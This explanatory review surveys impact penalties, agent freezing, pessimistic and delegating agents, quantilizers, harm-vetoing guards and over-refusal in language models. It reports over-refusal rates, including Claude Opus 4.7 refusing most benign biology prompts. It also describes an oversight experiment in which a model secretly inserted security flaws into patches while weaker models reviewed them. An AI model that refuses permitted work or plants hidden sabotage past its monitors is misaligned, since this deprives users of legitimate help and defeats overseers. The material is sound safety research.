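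Suppose a careful plan earns a reward of 24 and has an impact of 5, while a dangerous plan earns 116 and has an impact of 25. The careful plan beats doing nothing when the penalty weight λ is below 24/5 = 4.8. The dangerous plan beats the careful one when λ is below (116 − 24)/(25 − 5) = 4.6. If a designer starts λ at 100 and lowers it by 0.5 at a time, the agent does nothing for 190 steps, then chooses the dangerous plan on the next step, when λ reaches 4.5.

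| λ | Doing nothing | Careful plan | Dangerous plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −9.0 | Nothing |
| 4.7 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Careful plan |
| 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Dangerous plan |

Steps of 0.1 would have found the useful range, but the designer can't know that beforehand. If the dangerous plan earned 125, even the smallest steps would fail, because the agent would switch to that plan just below λ = 5, before the careful plan became worthwhile.

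Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward at a level that the agent can approach without much difficulty. With a cap of 30, the dangerous plan earns only 6 more than the careful one, and the useful range of λ widens to 0.3 to 4.8. The designer could then halve λ at each step without skipping over that range. The delivery robot is harder to fix this way because its shortcut earns only 1 more than careful delivery, so the cap would have to be between 10 and about 10.02.

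Naiff and Goel add that a designer may not notice when λ has become too low. The agent may foresee harmful long-term effects that people don't, so a trial can look safe when it isn't.

Some jobs may have no useful range of penalty strengths. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even the news that an AI has done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. They suggest leaving the intended result out of the penalty, for example by penalizing every effect of an AI except those of the message it sends. This lets the AI be useful, but the message could still be very dangerous.

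Experiments with penalties for specific safety violations, which are easier to define than impact, show that the useful range of penalty weights varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search through eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, for any that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalized level. None did in a navigation task called CarGoal. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program chose λ itself, up to a maximum. Raising that maximum from 2 to 5 in a simulated drone task cut the average cost of violations from 13.32 to 0.23. In tasks where the cost was already low, a high maximum could reduce reward without any benefit.

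In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more encouraging result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent pursues an imperfect reward and is penalized for departing from a default. This default is a random choice among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the designer's wishes. If some of these policies may turn out better than others, then some combination of reward and penalty strength makes the agent do better on average than the default, even if the reward carries very little information about what the designer wants.

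The penalty in this proof applies to the agent's choice of policy, not to the state of the world, so chaotic weather can't increase it. The proof shows that a useful setting exists for some suitable reward, but not how wide the useful range is or how a designer could find it.

### Toxic waste and oxygen

In the tuning example, the dangerous plan had the larger impact. But the safer process can have the larger impact in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, where the penalty counts kilograms of waste. Suppose two processes each earn 10, and one releases 1 kg of toxic waste while the other releases 5 kg of oxygen. The toxic process scores 10 − λ and the harmless one scores 10 − 5λ. The agent runs the toxic process for every λ between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant down when λ is above 10.

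If the penalty ignored oxygen, the harmless process would score 10 whatever the weight, and any positive λ would make the agent choose it. The deviation measure therefore needs to reflect how bad each change is. Attainable utility preservation allows this in principle, because a designer can choose auxiliary goals that represent what people value. Lindner and colleagues consider how to choose those goals an open problem, since it brings back the difficulty of listing everything that matters.

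Naiff and Goel think people's views about impact may be easier to learn than their values. People who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is important, and a designer could treat an action as high-impact if anyone thinks it is. Overestimating impact would make the agent less capable but not more dangerous. It would also make the agent more likely to do nothing, because with enough people, someone will think almost any action is high-impact.

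Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. This can work only if the penalty is high in the right cases. An agent that asked about releases of more than 2 kg would ask about the oxygen but release the toxic waste without asking. The delivery robot would ask before every movement.

### Comparing probabilities

For chaotic effects, Lindner and colleagues follow Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. The penalty would measure the difference between p(s_t | A) and p(s_t | B), the probabilities of each state at time t given the agent's actions A and the baseline's actions B. Both probabilities are averaged over disturbances that the agent didn't cause.

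In the courtyard, the chance of rain at each place is 30% whether or not the robot moves, so the weather no longer adds to the penalty and the useful range is again 1 to 10. Serious effects still add to the penalty. For example, an action that raised the chance of a hurricane from 1% to 20% would count as a difference of 0.19.

The designer also has to choose how to measure the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein's version compares a world where the AI is on with one where it is off. They reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this comparison because it is infinite when something has probability zero in one distribution and probability one in the other. They suggest measures with an upper limit but don't choose a specific one.

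A harder question is whose knowledge the probabilities should reflect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice over Bob, which decides a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein think this shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could have changed the result.

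Suppose an AI serves apricots for breakfast because it knows that this will change the result of an election. A penalty based on an ordinary election forecast would miss this, because the forecast is the same whichever breakfast the AI serves. A penalty based on everything the AI knows would catch it, but would also count every harmless change that the AI could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited foresight helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones, and it will help less as AI improves. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty based on probabilities.

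### Adjusting the weight during use

If nobody can choose a good λ in advance, a program can adjust it as the agent works, as researchers already do during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule, which raises λ when the expected cost of violations is above a chosen limit and lowers it when the cost is under the limit, but never below zero. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar rule to train robot controllers, because results with a fixed penalty depend heavily on the weight the designer picks.

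Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is in use. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), extends attainable utility preservation, which requires calculating how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal. CCO instead accepts any numerical scores, such as safety ratings from smaller language models. If q_i(s, a) is reviewer i's score for action a in state s, and a_0 is the default action, the penalty is

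Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0)|.

From a list of candidates, the agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ_t Δ(s, a), where U is its own rating of the action. Ties go to the default action. The program then observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation.

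As in attainable utility preservation, gains count as well as losses, so CCO also penalizes actions that the reviewers consider safer than the default.

### What the method guarantees

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first t + 1 actions is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1]/(t + 1),

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent takes the default action in every state. If λ̄ is 3, λ_0 is 0, and α and η are as before, the limit is 0.16 after 100 actions and 0.061 after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

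The proof depends on the agent no longer acting when the penalty is high. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes only default actions, which cause no loss by assumption, so λ stops rising. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every other candidate has a positive penalty, and that the program observes each loss correctly and immediately. A bounded delay in reporting losses weakens the guarantee only temporarily, but consistent reporting errors can weaken it permanently.

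How high λ has to be depends on how well the reviewers recognize harm. Suppose the agent never rates an action more than 1 above the default. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough to block them all. If the reviewers barely distinguish harmful actions from the default and the smallest penalty is 0.01, λ may have to be 100, which would also block most harmless actions.

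The method also does not make the agent as safe as possible, because λ keeps falling while there are no violations, and the agent takes more risks until violations resume. If risky actions look more useful to the agent, the violation rate will tend to rise towards the target.

### What it cost in task success

Overman and Bayati's main test used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, one each at high, medium and low effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten reviewers, all running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the default, and the agent's own rating of a patch depended on its effort level.

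The table shows how often CCO accepted a flawed patch and how often the accepted patch passed the project's tests, which a flawed patch could also do. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated pass rate for choosing randomly between the high-effort and low-effort patches, with the odds set so that flawed patches are accepted as often as with CCO.

| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
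|---|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO stayed close to its targets but solved far fewer problems. With a target of 5%, it solved 43, about half of the 87 solved without a penalty. That was only seven more than always choosing the low-effort patch, and CCO also accepted 15 flawed patches. It solved at most four more problems than random choice would be expected to. The reviewers' scores therefore seem to have added little, and the adjustment of λ probably accounts for most of the result. Unlike CCO, however, random choice requires knowing in advance how often patches are flawed.

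In another test, the share of sabotaged high-effort patches jumped from 20% to 80%. CCO accepted flawed patches 6.1% of the time, close to its 5% target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold accepted them 18.2% of the time.

A simpler version of the software test shows how much inaction the method can cause. The agent had four options: an ambitious patch with a 30% chance of being sabotaged, two safe patches that it rated almost as highly, and a default that amounted to deferring. Although a safe and useful patch was always available, the agent deferred 66.5% of the time with a target of 5% and 21.1% of the time with a target of 20%.

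The agent lost less reward in one of two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the average reward fell from 435 to 332.

Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with a fixed λ in a small grid world where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a winter trial of 70 steps, the agent with a fixed λ once waited 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares. The CCO agent never waited more than 12 steps in a row and visited 36 squares, but it harmed 55 animals compared with 19. In a summer trial, the CCO agent waited less and did less harm than the agent with a fixed λ. Over longer runs, when the two methods had nearly the same violation rate, CCO earned a total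 reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed λ.

These results are good evidence for adjusting λ when violations are frequent, visible and individually tolerable. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. CCO raises λ only after a violation, which is too late if the first one is irreversible.

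## Acting cautiously under uncertainty without freezing

Even without an impact penalty, an agent can stop acting if it judges each action by the worst outcome it considers plausible. Suppose a delivery robot can take any of three routes, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident. If it accepts only routes on which it can rule out an accident, it rejects all three. Raising the reward for the delivery doesn't help, because the test doesn't depend on the reward. Most remedies therefore base the agent's caution on what people do instead of on the no-op.

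### Why robots freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose the robot knows where a pedestrian is now, but its estimate of the pedestrian's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The range that has a 95% chance of containing the pedestrian is about 1.2 metres wide after one second and 5.9 metres wide after five. In a hall 5 metres wide, the five-second range can cover the full width, so a single pedestrian appears to block every path. Many researchers therefore tried to predict people's movements more precisely.

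*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better prediction can't solve the freezing problem in general. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, each extra person would take up floor space, making the robot's best path longer or riskier until no free path remained. Even in a sparse crowd, the robot has to go around a few people walking shoulder to shoulder, although they might gladly let it through. The robot treats their paths as fixed, whereas people in a crowd constantly make room for each other. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also treats growing uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation as separate causes.

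### Modelling cooperation

Trautman's remedy predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole paths. Write f_R for the robot's path, f_1 to f_n for the paths of n people, and z for the observations so far. The model, called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), is

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) ⋯ p(f_n | z).

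The separate probabilities describe where each person, and the robot, would go if nobody reacted to anybody else. The factor ψ makes a set of paths less probable if any two of them come too close. At each moment, each pair contributes

1 − 0.99 exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two and h is a safety distance. (The strength, 0.99 here, is adjustable.) This contribution is 0.01 if they would collide, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times that distance.

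The robot samples many sets of paths, finds the most probable set, and takes the first step of its own path in that set. It then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation. A future in which the robot and a pedestrian both move aside a little can now be more probable than one in which the robot makes a long detour. If the pedestrian doesn't move aside, the new observations outweigh the earlier prediction and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot too aggressive and possibly dangerous.

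He first tested IGP on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of 10 runs, the planner started where a real walker had started and had to cross the same crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the walkers and 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation and usually went around the crowd. Because the crowd in the video had already parted for the real walker, the test showed that IGP could anticipate a gap but not whether people would open one for a robot.

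### The cafeteria trial

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* by sending a real robot across 6 metres of a busy university cafeteria 488 times. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

The table compares three of the planners. The cooperative planners ran in thin crowds more often than the noncooperative planner did, so the last column shows their results recalculated for the noncooperative planner's mix of crowd densities.

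| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| IGP that also predicts people's destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one, and still about twice as often after the adjustment. The noncooperative planner crept along the walls to avoid the crowd and rarely stood still, but its steering wasn't precise enough to move that close to the walls safely.

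A fourth planner did freeze. It drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it considered safe and had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. People steering the robot by remote control did better than all the planners at every density and never needed an emergency stop, so there was often a safe way through.

The cooperative planners depend on people noticing the robot and being willing to make room. At first, the cafeteria's customers hardly noticed it, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. The operator also stayed within a few metres, which probably influenced the crowd. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where even remote control was extremely hard, all the self-steering planners that kept moving failed consistently.

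Later work reduced freezing but didn't end it. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) had the robot predict where it might freeze and steer away early, which cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) still addresses the same problem, for robots that can see only part of a mixed crowd.

It's hard to tell how close such methods are to a solution. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the robot in denser crowds than it met during development. According to *Walking with Robots* (2026), most of this research takes place in simulations and laboratories. Tuning a robot on people's ratings could even teach it to stop too often. *Look Further* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people rated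 stopping as a robot's most polite and most trusted behaviour.

### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

A model of cooperation helps when designers know what the agent will face. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent for dangers nobody has listed in advance. Its pessimism is adjustable because planning for the worst conceivable case can do more harm than good, as Gaskett found in a 2003 study they cite.

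The agent starts with a set of world models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it keeps the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a number β, then follows the policy

argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν),

where ν ranges over the models it kept, and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent thus picks the policy whose worst case is best.

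Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar method is worth 0.6 in all of them. A new method is worth 0.9 in the first two but 0 in the third, where it causes a disaster. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models and chooses the new method. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and chooses the familiar one. Without the familiar method, the more cautious agent would have no option worth more than 0 in the worst case.

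This is where the mentor comes in. The mentor is a person, or a program known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to its current beliefs. It then calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It asks if

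Y = 0 or X > Y + Z,

where Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from 0 to 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.6, the agent asks with a probability of 10%. If every option has a worst-case value of 0, it always asks.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

If the agent's models include the true world and its models of the mentor include the mentor's policy, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The probability that the agent asks for help also falls towards zero.

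Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, provided that the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. Let μ_E be a model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start, then the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause E is at most

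(1 − β) / w(μ_E).

The proof relies on μ_E making the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so any evidence before then that counts against one counts equally against the other. The true model is unlikely ever to lose much of its initial probability. A large enough β therefore keeps μ_E in the set, even if the designers don't know what E is. There, μ_E gives a value of 0 to any policy that would cause E immediately.

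The required caution can be extreme. If μ_E starts with a probability of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. An agent that cautious has to consider many strange worlds, and it may have to ask for help very often at first. The theorems don't establish when it will need less help. Cohen and Hutter note that exact calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

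The agent can still learn to do new things. If the mentor causes E and the next reward is above zero, that reward rules out μ_E, which then no longer deters the agent from causing E. The theory assumes that real rewards always exceed some small positive number so that this can happen. Until the mentor causes E, the agent has no incentive to do so, even if E would be something good, such as the first cure for a disease.

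An agent like this can also outperform its mentor. Suppose heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect agents to outperform their mentors in realistic settings too, because people often overlook patterns that an observer could be 99% sure of, but they argue this informally and don't test it in an experiment.

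The guarantee depends heavily on the mentor. If the mentor doesn't answer when every policy has a worst-case value of 0, all policies tie, and the formula picks one arbitrarily. A designer could make the agent do nothing then, but it would freeze in the situations where it needs help. A reckless mentor is also dangerous, because the theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. If the mentor takes a terrible risk and no harm results, the agent learns that the risk was acceptable.

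### Quantilizers

A quantilizer avoids worst cases altogether and limits how far the agent may depart from ordinary human behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A program that always picks the highest-scoring plan will cause a crash if doing so earns the most.

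A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that people would choose for the task. It ranks these plans by the designer's imperfect score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people would choose it. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people. If c is a cost that is never negative, then

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_people[c].

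Suppose q is 0.01 and one human plan in a million leads to disaster. In the worst case, every disastrous plan scores well enough to reach the top 1%, and the quantilizer picks one with probability 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the human risk. An agent that always picked the highest-scoring plan would be certain to cause disaster if a disastrous plan scored highest.

The bound applies to a single choice. If the agent made 10,000 independent choices at this risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. The risk also depends on whether the agent ranks whole plans or single steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and people take each one 1% of the time, independently. If those steps all score highest, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at each step is certain to take all three. A quantilizer that picks from the top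 1% of whole plans would cause the disaster at most one time in 10,000.

A quantilizer keeps acting as long as the people it imitates usually act and enough of their plans are useful. Suppose people in some job do nothing 99.5% of the time and something useful 0.5% of the time. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of their plans would then do nothing half the time. In a situation that no person has faced, the base distribution may contain no useful plans.

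Careless people weaken the safety bound. At q = 0.01, if one human plan in 1,000 is disastrous, the chance of disaster is limited to 10%. If one in 100 is disastrous, the limit rises to 100%, which gives no protection. The cost c also includes harms that nobody noticed, so the unforeseen effects behind the Paralysis Argument are a problem here too. The bound would allow up to a hundred times the harm that ordinary plans do by accident.

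### Delegating to a human

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a human. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that limits the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The limit holds even where some mistakes are permanent, but it requires an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter's own result covers a far wider range of worlds but holds only in the long run.

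In 2021, Kosoy suggested a reference value for judging such agents, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, discuss this proposal alongside their own baseline, the value V_0 of deploying no agent at all. They add a second reference value, V_⊥, for a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. An outcome V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

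V ≤ ηV_⊥ + (1 − η)V_0.

In their example, a marker moves around a 48-by-48 grid that has one good spot and one bad spot. Without an agent, people have already brought the marker fairly close to the good spot and keep moving it closer, so V_0 is about 7.8, while V_⊥ is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5 because it has undone half of what people achieved or would have achieved.

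Marklund and colleagues use their baseline to evaluate an agent, while an impact penalty uses a baseline to restrain the agent. They count an agent as beneficial if it improves on V_0, however much it changes things, and give it no credit for leaving everything as it would have been.

Both reference values also work better than the no-op for a self-driving car on a highway, because a person is driving if there is no agent or if the agent always delegates. The two values could still differ, because someone who has to take over at short notice may drive worse than someone who has been driving all along.

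Delegation prevents freezing only if the human can respond in time. In the example of the car that steered into a fence, the driver might have needed too long to take over. An agent can also delegate too much, as Overman and Bayati's did in the simpler version of their software test. Its performance then approaches the human's, which is a low standard if the human is careless or has never faced the situation before.

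### Vetoing actions that might cause harm

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guard, a separate program that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derive estimates that are unlikely to be too low, even though the guard doesn't know which theory of the world is true.

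Like Cohen and Hutter, they use the fact that if the true theory starts with probability P\*, the chance that its probability ever falls below δP\* is at most δ. If the guard keeps every theory whose current probability is above some cut-off lower than δP\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ it always keeps the true theory. In that case, the real risk of an action is no greater than the highest risk predicted by any theory the guard keeps.

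The following example has three theories, with current probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The guard vetoes any action whose highest predicted risk is above 1%.

| Route | Reward | Risk in the 90% theory | Risk in the 9% theory | Risk in the 1% theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Normal | 6 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Slow | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the guard considers only the first theory and allows the fast route, for a reward of 10. With a cut-off of 5%, it also considers the second theory, and the best permitted route earns 6. With a cut-off of 0.5%, it considers all three theories and vetoes every route, so the reward is 0. A guard that averaged over the theories would estimate the fast route's risk at 0.57% and allow it, but that estimate could be far too low if the third theory were true.

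The cut-off of 0.5% isn't unusually strict. It keeps the true theory in the set with 95% probability only if that theory started with a probability above 10%. For a theory that started at one in a million, the cut-off would have to be below 0.000005%.

Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't need a cut-off. It multiplies each theory's predicted risk by the theory's current probability, divides by δP\*, and takes the highest result. With δ = 0.05 and P\* = 0.1, even the slow route gets a bound of 18%, because the calculation multiplies the most likely theory's risk of 0.1% by 180. A guard using this bound would also veto all three routes.

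These bounds alone don't prevent freezing. The agent can keep working only if some action is safe enough under every remaining theory, and in a novel situation there may be none. Vetoes can also prolong the problem, because an agent that never takes the normal route won't learn whether the third theory is right about it.

A human can supply the missing evidence by taking the normal route instead, much as the mentor does for the pessimistic agent. After 18 harmless trips, the third theory's probability falls from 1% to just under 0.5%, so the guard stops considering that theory and allows the route. But if the third theory were true, the chance of harm on at least one of those trips would be about 52%.

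## Refusal and excessive caution in language models

The delivery robot stays where it is when a guard vetoes every route. A language model that refuses a request still writes a reply, but that reply gives the user little and can hardly hurt anyone. Refusal is therefore a language model's no-op, and training that only penalizes harmful replies favours refusal for the same reason that penalties alone favour doing nothing.

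### When refusing scores best

Developers usually finish a chat model's training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a person or another program scores them. Suppose an answer earns 1 for being useful and loses λ if it does harm, while a refusal scores 0. If an answer has probability p of doing harm, it scores 1 − λp on average, so the model should answer whenever p is below 1/λ.

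With λ = 10, the model refuses every request with more than a 10% chance of harm. Among requests with a 20% chance of harm, four out of five refusals are over-refusals, meaning the request was safe to fulfil.

In 2022, Anthropic found that an assistant it had trained on people's comparisons of pairs of replies often answered sensitive questions evasively. In *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, Bai and colleagues explained that the people comparing replies had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions. They trained a new assistant to explain its objections instead.

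### Measuring over-refusal

Tests for over-refusal began to appear in 2023. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench is a larger set of similar prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both in a typical way, with 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

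A test also has to include harmful requests, or a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Even then, some ways of combining the results on harmful and harmless requests favour refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, but some of its measures merge the first two into "safe output", because graders disagree about replies that open with a warning. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on those measures. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were justified. This score also favours refusal, since if half the requests are harmful, refusing everything earns an F1 of 0.67 and answering everything earns 0. Artificial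 Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that covers both kinds of error, built from four public tests and a new one that tries common tricks for getting round refusals.

Recent models rarely over-refuse on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models came close to the best possible score on the classic over-refusal collections. Their true over-refusal rates may be even lower, because the graders sometimes counted answers as refusals. A person checked 100 replies, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify, and nearly all of the graders' mistakes were of this kind.

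Models over-refuse more on newer prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign prompts. Across all the models tested, those with higher safety scores tended to over-refuse more (rank correlation 0.84). Models refused 16.3% of benign questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. The SSP-Bench results were almost unrelated to XSTest scores, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence that a model handles unfamiliar wording well.

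Some of the highest refusal rates come from biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) used 36 prompts in three tiers of risk and ran each one five times. In the benign tier, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Both refused everything in the other two tiers, so Opus 4.7's extra caution gave no extra protection on this test. With the same standard wording, DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in any tier. A ranking by refusal rate alone would put Opus 4.7 at the top or the bottom, depending on whether more refusals counted as better or worse. One alternative framing of the prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7% and DeepSeek R1's from 0% to 31.1%.

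Cautious models don't always over-refuse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a health-care robot. The models refused 11.9% of benign instructions on average, and those that committed fewer safety violations did not refuse more. But within families that had few violations, the more conservative versions over-refused more, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 33.5%. The formula above suggests that this is because raising λ in one model reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals, while a model that estimates p more accurately can make fewer errors of both kinds.

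### Changing the rewards and the examples

The simplest remedy is to grade helpfulness and harmlessness separately and reward both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes several earlier versions of this. *Constitutional AI* combined the two grades. The later Safe RLHF rewards helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, much like the methods that adjust λ during training. Each gives the model a reason to answer, but someone still has to choose the weight or the limit.

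A designer can also penalize needless refusals. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method splits a written policy into clauses and grades replies against each one, so training can correct needless refusals separately from harmful answers. Suppose λ is 10 and refusing a safe request carries a penalty of 2. Refusing then scores −2(1 − p) on average, so answering is better whenever p is below 25%, compared with 10% without this penalty. The model answers more safe requests, but it also answers requests with a 20% chance of harm that it used to refuse.

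Training on safe requests that look unsafe instead improves the model's estimate of p. A model that reacts to the word "kill" might treat the question about the Python process as a 30% risk. After enough similar examples, it can learn that the risk is close to zero and answer the question without becoming more willing to help with an actual killing. The near-perfect scores on XSTest may partly reflect such training, though the *SSP-Bench* results suggest that the improvement doesn't fully carry over to new prompts.

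Training methods still differ in which error they reduce. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* compared two existing methods for models that reason before they answer. SafeChain reduced refusals of benign requests but gave little protection against harmful ones. R2D refused most harmful requests but also many benign ones. The paper's method has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. This method had the best F1 scores with every model tested, but some models still refused a noticeable share of benign requests.

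### From refusals to safe completions

All of these remedies treat the choice as answering or refusing. OpenAI's 2025 method, safe completions, also allows replies in between. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information. It responded to the user's apparent intent rather than to how dangerous the answer would be.

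Training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the written safety policy with each request and produces an example reply. It can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. The new model then learns from these examples without seeing the policy. In the second stage, graders give each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

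r = h · s.

A refusal can still be somewhat helpful if it includes an explanation and a safer alternative. Suppose the graders give the following scores to four replies to a question that could serve good or bad purposes.

| Reply | h | s | Reward for safety alone | Reward h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Refusal with safer alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
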